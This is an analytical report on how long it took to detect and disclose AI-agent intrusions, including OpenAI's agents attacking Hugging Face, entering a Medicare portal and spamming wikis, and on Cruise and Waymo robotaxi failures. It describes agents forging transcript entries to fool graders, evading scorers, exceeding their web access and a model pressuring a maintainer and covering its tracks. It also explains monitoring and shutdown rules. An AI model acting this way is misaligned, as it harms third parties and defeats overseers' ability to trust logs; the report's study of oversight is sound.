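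That is more than 500 messages an hour for five days, which no person on call could have followed. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. Of 533 agents already active there when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Some refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and added, "We won't." None of this would have been easy to see from a single agent's record, because each agent contributed a fragment of the work, and some ruined their own test runs to get information for the others.

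Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have gained them anything.

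Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI supplied more data when they asked for it, but they had no direct access to the company's systems and could not question the research model. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from what they published. They took no payment but used free computing worth about $400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they drafted the report with some worry that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

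They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation, the events of May and of 19 July fell outside the dates they covered, and they did not see the technical report before it came out. What is known about the delays, including who at OpenAI noticed what and why the June run continued, therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The lack of the employees' reasoning is more serious here, because the most important decision in the timeline was an employee's advice not to stop.

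Recognizing the agents' faults was slow even for investigators who knew what had happened. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These assistants made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and one described an attacking agent's deception in misleadingly mild terms. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed a lie.

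### Records that the agents could alter

Any such reconstruction is reliable only if the records are true. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to change them, and some partly succeeded by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. They saw only small, obvious trials of the method and found no case in which an agent had used it to hide something important.

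OpenAI appears to claim the opposite in its technical report. It accepts that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both accounts might be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that the outsiders received. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, and Wijk and colleagues call their copies the real transcripts. Until someone explains it, Wijk and colleagues' finding deserves more weight, because they describe the false entries they found and OpenAI offers only a general assurance.

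Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out subtler tampering, since skilled tampering leaves little evidence, and their automated search missed at least one case that they knew about. OpenAI copied the message board for them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems to edit it. The investigators thought agents probably had not changed the board in any important way, but they had no transcripts from that day to check.

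The two accounts agree on motive. The agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, and neither OpenAI nor the outsiders found much sign that they tried to fool people. The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and often spelled out what they were trying to fake. An observer who read this reasoning would probably have caught the deception, but could have been misled by the commands alone. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes Greenblatt as saying that lacking those written thoughts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

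### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI based its fix on that reasoning. Under the rules it announced on 18 August, monitors run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. First, classifiers that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

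OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something of concern. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff. The staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. The alarm of 27 June was genuine, and staff had already traced it that day to agents using an improvised message board. To stop the run, they would not have needed to foresee an attack on another company, any more than Knight's engineers needed to know what Power Peg was before disconnecting the router. The rule works only if such behaviour counts as severe enough for a page. OpenAI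 was still drawing up its list of triggers in late August, but the draft includes unauthorised coordination between agents.

If everyone meets the targets, the decision to pause a run comes within an hour. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a one-hour response would have prevented most of the damage there. But the hour starts only when the monitors flag the activity, however late that is, and the agents may keep acting for some time after the decision. OpenAI was also still working on a system that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page. Until that system is in place, the agents keep running if a page goes unanswered.

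Pausing work is disruptive, which can tempt staff to clear an alert too readily. A test can usually restart the next day, but pausing a large training run holds up far more equipment and people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that after July the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

It is also unclear how long written reasoning will remain a good guide. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research, some of it by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought. Yet OpenAI partly developed Astra, the model that followed, with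 a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model loops its computation back through itself and writes out fewer of the steps. Tech Brew reported that Astra makes limited use of the technique, but that Pachocki describes the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing". The classifiers that read internal activity may make up for some of the loss, but how much is unknown because the July agents wrote their plans out in full.

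### A replay with the answer known

OpenAI tested the new monitors on the July events. According to its August accounts, the system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI does not say which activity it counts as the first, or when the alert would have gone out. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert "more than a day before" would have gone out by early morning on 10 July at the latest. Agents had been on the internet since just after midnight on 8 July, and at 08:30 on 9 July they broke into a program that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud service. An alert at the latest possible time could have protected Hugging Face, but it would have come about 20 hours after the break-in to the program on Modal.

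The more basic objection is that OpenAI designed, ran and graded the replay itself, already knowing what had happened in the incident. The company says that during its investigation it improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". It does not make clear how much of that tuning was in the version used in the replay. A monitor adjusted to recognise July's behaviour should catch it in a replay, but the next failure may look different, as the July message board looked different from the one in May. OpenAI also gave no figure for false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every run would have passed the same test. Wijk and colleagues did not check the replay, which was outside their scope.

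In a fairer trial, outsiders would test the monitors after their design was frozen, using incidents the designers had not seen mixed with many ordinary runs. Even a good result would show only that the monitors send an alert. Staff received a timely alert on 27 June, and the replay depends on the assumption that they would have acted differently on a new one.

OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Path to Astra*, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is probably true but not very informative, because those safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. OpenAI had to leave them off to run the test.

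### The hours between alarm and shutdown

The 30-minute rule might have stopped the agents earlier on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03. If the rule had been in force and the system had paged staff at once, they would have had until 12:33 to show that the alarm was false or pause the runs. Agents read the cloud secrets at 14:43, took control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created the administrator account at 16:48. Staff began stopping runs at 17:37, about five hours after the rule would have required a pause.

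The rule might still have failed that day, because staff cannot pause a run until they know which one to pause. The alert concerned accounts associated with Artifactory, and OpenAI connected it with ExploitGym only later. The new monitors read each agent's reasoning and actions, so their alerts should identify the run at fault, but staff will still need time to decide and act.

An automatic stop would help most here. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, and *Path to Astra* describes monitors on the public version of Astra that can already halt suspicious activity by themselves. But an automatic stop still depends on a monitor that the agents cannot tamper with, and on 19 July they obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

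## Intrusions by AI agents that were found weeks or months later

In May and June 2026, while some of OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another in the company's package store, others were doing the same on DSEWiki, a public German-language wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents began posting there on 24 May. The public learned of it 103 days later, on 4 September, from a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective, an independent research group.

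OpenAI had given these agents web access, supposedly just to read, for timed web-research tasks, so they had not broken out of a sandbox to reach the web. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reviewed the researchers' findings and concluded that the agents were leaving one another answers to finish within the time limit.

### One moderator and 13,000 edits

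A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, nine days after they began, and cleaned them up as spam. The agents had been posting lists of links, which looked like spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits.

The agents made about 77 edits an hour, day and night. A volunteer who spent 20 seconds on each edit would have needed 72 hours, or more than ten hours a day for a week. Deleting a whole page removes many edits at once, but the agents could write new pages faster than one person could find and remove them. They also noticed the deletions and took steps to preserve their messages. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, so blocking accounts one at a time would have been just as slow.

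A quicker moderator would still only have removed messages, without affecting the agents that wrote them. A moderator with the power to lock the site against all edits could have ended the posting there, however many agents took part, much as disconnecting the router would have stopped Knight's orders. But the agents could also write on other sites, and only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. A moderator might have guessed from these names whom to contact, though they are weak evidence on a site that anyone can edit.

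### What the researchers inferred and what OpenAI confirmed

The researchers thought that OpenAI ran the agents and had found out about the wiki in June, mainly because of the account names and because visitors with links to OpenAI came to the wiki shortly before the posting stopped. They write that agent activity "plummeted" a day after OpenAI found out, "likely due to OpenAI intervention" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). Activity fell to zero on 22 June, which would put OpenAI's discovery at about 21 June, four weeks after the first posts.

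The timing suggests that OpenAI intervened, but the batch of tests may have ended by itself. If OpenAI did intervene, it stopped those agents but not the behaviour, because another burst of edits on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July. An intervention would also matter to the history of the Hugging Face break-in, because it would mean that someone at OpenAI knew agents were running a message board on a public site less than a week before on-call staff found the one in Artifactory and advised that the run could continue.

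On 5 September, the day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company called the behaviour misalignment, meaning its models had acted in ways it did not intend, and accepted that it needed to disclose more. It did not say when it had learned of the posts. Unnamed people had earlier told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, and that some investigators who wanted to look further had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It has not confirmed or denied the June date.

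Published counts of the posts differ. Willison's figure of 13,000 covers a single week, while Nolan gives more than 15,000 edits in total, SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives 18,000 messages. Edits and messages are slightly different units, and the researchers updated their report after publishing it, which may explain some of the difference. Reported durations range from six weeks to about two months. The DSEWiki edits ran from 24 May to 2 July, just under six weeks, but Willison's timeline starts with test edits on another wiki on 11 May.

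More sites came to light within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. He and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most held only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not tell which company was behind most of them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents made close to 30 edits to one of the sites, a chemistry teacher's wiki, between May and July. Von Arx's group counted credible signs of agents on 23 previously unreported sites, in a report carried by Euronext, but she cautioned, "We have no idea how much is out there." The same report quotes Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki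 and five other affected wikis, as saying OpenAI had not been in touch.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI found a more serious case itself by searching old records. In June 2026, it had asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

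The best timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the events in Australian time. The agent entered the portal between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

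The break-in went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited another 29 before telling the agency. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives the total as 84 days instead of 83, apparently because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

In the email, OpenAI said that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, he said that the agent had written files to the server. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did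 not support this, but the email shows that OpenAI had told Services Australia about at least one such file two weeks before the announcement.

The harm from the agent's own acts seems to have been small, but the weakness it had used stayed open, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew of it and Services Australia did not. The harm model at the start of the report leaves out this risk because it covers only harm done before the unwanted acts end. Whenever the victim has something to repair, a fourth delay also matters, the one between an operator's discovery and its warning to the affected party.

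Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for that delay before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". A short message in August naming the portal and the method would probably have been enough. Services Australia did not need to know why the agent had done it, or whether the agent had visited other sites, to start checking one server. OpenAI did have some reason to wait, since a vague warning can give its recipient days of work and the company had many possible victims to sort through.

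The delays at the receiving end would have occurred even if OpenAI had sent its message sooner. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Nobody saw it until a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff began validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

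Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written. The agency had a round-the-clock security centre but had apparently noticed nothing in nearly three months. This is a reason to doubt that the owners of attacked systems will detect such intrusions themselves.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that they include a new regulator, mandatory reporting of incidents within a fixed time and a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not said how long companies will have to report an incident. The police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally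 reported a crime. For now, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies in Australia decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten the 29-day reporting delay but not the 54-day detection delay. It could even lengthen the detection delay, because a company that does not search its records finds nothing it must report, and the proposed offence would give it another reason not to search. The plan to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time may offset this. The law could also require companies to search their records.

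### Tests at other laboratories

The best-documented cases involve OpenAI's agents, but other developers have had similar ones. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its models that dated back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May. Both announcements came within about four months of the incidents, so neither company took longer than that to notice. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic and Meta had each connected tests to the internet by accident, and that Meta's model then exploited a weakness at another company.

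In July, AI agents acted outside the scope of tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately connected the tests to the internet so that agents could find their own tools as a real attacker would, according to OpenAI's account of the incident. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters. Across 122 runs with seven models, it identified 19 out-of-scope actions, which came from 10 runs (about 8%). Runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two.

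In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created false identities and pressed one maintainer to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. It learned of the problem because its general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases at AISI and the companies had this lack of monitoring in common. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, called AISI's experiment good science but agreed that monitoring should have been running from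 the start. An experienced maintainer expects strangers to offer bad code, and that wariness was also a kind of safeguard here, but few victims are as well prepared.

The table gives the main dates in 2026.

| Unwanted act | Date of act | Date found | Who found it | When the affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on DSEWiki | From 24 May | 2 June | A moderator, who treated them as spam | The moderator saw the posts directly; the host said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him |
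| The link between those posts and OpenAI's agents | From 24 May | About 21 June, if the researchers' inference is right | OpenAI, then outside researchers, who published on 4 September | From the researchers' report on 4 September, at the latest |
| Entry into the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI, through a review of old records | 10 September, in an email read on 11 September |
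| Misuse of information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website | Summer | By 25 September | OpenAI | By 25 September |
| Actions outside the scope of AISI's tests | July | By early August | AISI, through general network monitoring | The maintainer dealt with the agent directly |

### What a search of old records can do

OpenAI found the Medicare case through retrospective review, which is a search of stored records for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Such a review can find acts that left the victim no obvious sign, though too late to prevent them. When investigators learn of a new kind of misbehaviour, they can search the same records again for it.

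Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had contacted dozens of organisations. Its agents had bypassed access controls, used exposed login details, entered text that websites treated as commands, read internal files and posted spam. In at least 53 cases, an agent had uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an image-hosting site as an unlisted link. These users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but not to have their images uploaded to other sites. An uploaded image can stay online long after the agent's run has ended, so someone can still remove it even if it is found late. By 6 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations.

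The week before the hearing in Sydney, Information Age reported, OpenAI said it was using its own models to review about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, on about 7,000 specialised chips and at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. People could not do the first reading of that much data. Suppose a review covers one billion runs and the automatic search wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would have 100,000 false alarms to dismiss, which would take about 50 working years at an hour each. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would reduce this to about six months of work, but a stricter search may also miss more real cases.

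Reviews are also limited by the records they rely on. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so it will not find anything earlier. It also depends on accurate logs, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in some of the July transcripts. Reviewers can recognise only what they have thought to look for. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but the value of that answer depends on how thoroughly it had looked.

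Outsiders can also carry out a review. Von Arx and her colleagues began by asking whether agents had left traces on the public internet, and rebuilt DSEWiki's deleted pages from its edit history. They did not need OpenAI's permission, but they could see only what agents had left in public and had to guess who ran them, a question OpenAI's records would settle. Neither method would have found everything alone. Outsiders could not easily have discovered the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI might not have told the public about the wiki.

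### Why the average delay misleads

The average delay in these cases understates the usual time to discovery because it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found yet, which tend to have the longest delays. Suppose ten intrusions happen on 1 June, and five are discovered after 30 days and the other five after 300. On 1 October, an analyst who knows only of the first five will report an average of 30 days, when the true average is 165.

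Public lists also lack many of the shortest delays, because a company may never disclose a case in which a monitor stopped the agent within minutes. Nobody knows whether the lists omit more short delays or more long ones, and collecting more disclosed cases would not settle it if companies and outsiders kept finding and disclosing them in the same way.

When a retrospective review finds an intrusion, the delay also reflects when the review took place more than how well the agent hid. OpenAI started looking after the Hugging Face break-in. If it had looked in early July, it might have found the Medicare case within three weeks, and without the attack on Hugging Face the case might still be unknown. If incidents had been spread evenly from 1 November 2025 to 12 August 2026 and a single search had found them all on the last day, their average delay would have been 142 days, however easy each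 was to recognise.

A company can estimate how much its search missed by planting known failures in its records and counting how many the reviewers find, although they may be better at spotting planted failures than real ones. It can also compare two independent searches, as biologists do when they estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company finds 80 affected websites, outsiders find 20, and 8 are on both lists. The company has found 8 of the outsiders' 20, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all affected sites, there are about 200 in total, and about 108 of them are on neither list.

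That estimate requires both sides to share lists that identify each site, and it assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. The assumption is doubtful here because agents that post thousands of messages under names such as OpenAIResearcher are easy for everyone to find, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

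## Robotaxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, make their mistakes in front of passengers, other drivers and police, whereas nobody at Services Australia noticed OpenAI's agent entering its server. Even so, the companies that run the cars have been slow to find or fix some faults. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing the buses, and this continued for months after Waymo updated its software. In San Francisco, a Cruise car caused part of the harm in one incident during a manoeuvre that was meant to make the car safe.

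### What the car decides and what remote staff can do

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi business. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on SAE International's scale of driving automation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without human help, but only in certain areas or conditions, and that it must also handle its own failures and bring itself to a safe stop.

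When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to remote assistance staff, who give the car information or advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these staff do not continuously watch any car. They answer a request, then return to a pool to wait for the next one, which may come from a different car.

Most of the detail comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Gerardo Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot drive them. Waymo's letter describes staff tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Staff usually take a few seconds to answer, and in most cases the car has already resolved the question by then. The car's software can also reject their advice. Specially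 trained Waymo staff can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had done so only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

By default, a robotaxi that cannot safely continue performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means pulling over and stopping. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if nobody answers a request. Waymo designed its cars to pull over when they cannot keep a stable connection with remote staff and when they detect a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it.

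Under this arrangement, remote staff hear about a problem only if the car's software registers one. The software can request help when it has low confidence in its reading of a scene, but a misreading made with high confidence would not trigger a request.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, another car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

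Cruise commissioned two investigations. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Mellon safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote 109 pages, largely about who at Cruise knew what and whom they told, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote 86 pages on the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Because of these errors, the car carried on when it should have made an emergency stop.

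Pulling over makes sense after most collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The software that had just assessed the collision wrongly also had to determine whether the car could move, so pulling over relied on the same faulty information as the driving it was meant to replace. Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down where that is simple and cheap depends on the shutdown itself doing no harm. For a car that has hit a person, the closest thing to a harmless shutdown is to stay where it is.

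Remote staff would have had little chance of stopping the dragging. At a walking pace of 3 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about four and a half seconds, and Waymo's staff take seconds to answer even a routine question. A person could have prevented the dragging only if the car had needed that person's approval to move after the impact.

A Waymo collision that federal regulators began investigating in January 2026 went differently. The car was travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, when it braked and hit a child. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child, who had minor injuries, had already walked to the side of the road. This was a much easier case than Cruise's, so it doesn't show what a Waymo car would do if someone were underneath it,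 especially as Waymo says its cars are also designed to pull over after a collision.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise met officials of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on the morning after the collision. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Cruise later reported that one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose in the meeting that its car had moved forward after the impact and dragged the woman.

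According to the Quinn Emanuel investigation, as reported by Electrek (2024), Cruise tried to send regulators a 45-second video that showed the car dragging the pedestrian, but only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues". Even if this explanation is accurate, Cruise could still have told regulators about the dragging. Short summaries of the episode need some caution, because Dan Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report, thought that four of the five news stories he had read about the report were probably written by people who had not read it.

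The omission mattered because Cruise kept its permits for 22 days after the collision, and any of its cars running the same software could have made the same mistake, though the circumstances were rare. As with OpenAI's late warning to Services Australia, the company knew of a hazard before the people who could have acted on it did.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the consequences for Cruise. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees. The US Department of Justice was among the agencies investigating. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise (2024) said that a judge had ordered it to submit the law firm's report along with its proposed settlement.

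### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children, and stay stopped. Austin's school buses have cameras on their stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side, to photograph vehicles that break this rule. Between the start of the school year and late November 2025, the school district documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars. The district wrote that one car went by just after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road" (quoted by Michigan Public, 2025).

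Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* traces the federal investigation to a different source, a media report about a Waymo taxi passing a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened the investigation on 17 October.

The early evidence that is public therefore came from bus cameras and a news report. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether the passes had been happening all along without Waymo catching them or acting on them. Waymo had material to search, since its cars also carry cameras. But a trip in which a car passes a bus without touching anyone may look ordinary in the operator's records unless someone has written a search for that mistake. The bus cameras worked well because they checked one clear rule and did not depend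 on the robotaxi's interpretation of the scene.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company had finished updating their software by 17 November, without any garage visits.

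Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after the update. The Robot Report notes that, by the district's count, five of the 19 passes came after Waymo assured the district that new software would solve the problem. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports another on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the new software. Two more followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one on 25 March, 128 days after Waymo completed the update. Like OpenAI when it rebuilt Artifactory, Waymo had found a real defect and changed the software without stopping the behaviour.

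The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were usually boarding and leaving buses, a remedy that did not require anyone to understand the fault. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The pass on 12 January happened at about 7:55 a.m. while a bus was loading, so no such restriction was in force by then. A pause of a few hours on school days in one city would have lost Waymo some fares and inconvenienced some customers, but it would have prevented most of the remaining passes, whatever their cause.

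On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, and schools were on holiday for part of that period. The number of passes recorded by bus cameras, as a share of the times a Waymo car met a loading bus, would be more convincing evidence.

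Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at this one task. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows how often people pass buses that have no cameras.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

According to the NTSB's account of the 12 January pass, a Waymo car with nobody in it was heading east on East Oltorf Street as a bus loaded students on the other side. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. After a fourth car passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

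The car had stopped correctly and might have stayed where it was if nobody had answered. The remote worker's answer led it to pass the bus illegally, even though the worker had time to look and the weather was clear. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The four cars that drove past might have suggested to the worker that the bus was no longer loading. Waymo also assesses its remote staff on both speed and accuracy, which might encourage quick answers, though there is no evidence that it did so here.

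Markey's office used the case to question Waymo's assurance that its software can reject bad advice. The objection is fair, because the software must identify advice as unsafe before it can reject it, and this car had requested help because its software was uncertain. His office also asked whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither is likely to explain the bad advice. Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and the worker was in Michigan. The median delay on Waymo's American connections is about 150 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters when a bus is stopped with its stop arms out.

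A better rule would account for the harm each mistake could do. A car that wrongly drives on may hit a child, while one that waits for a bus that has finished loading delays the traffic behind it by perhaps a minute. Waymo could require two people to agree before a car moves past a possible school bus, or have the car wait until its own sensors detect that the lights are off.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

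On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars caused problems by waiting for an answer. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports a peak of 130,000 customers without power. Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them had crowded the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to reach him.

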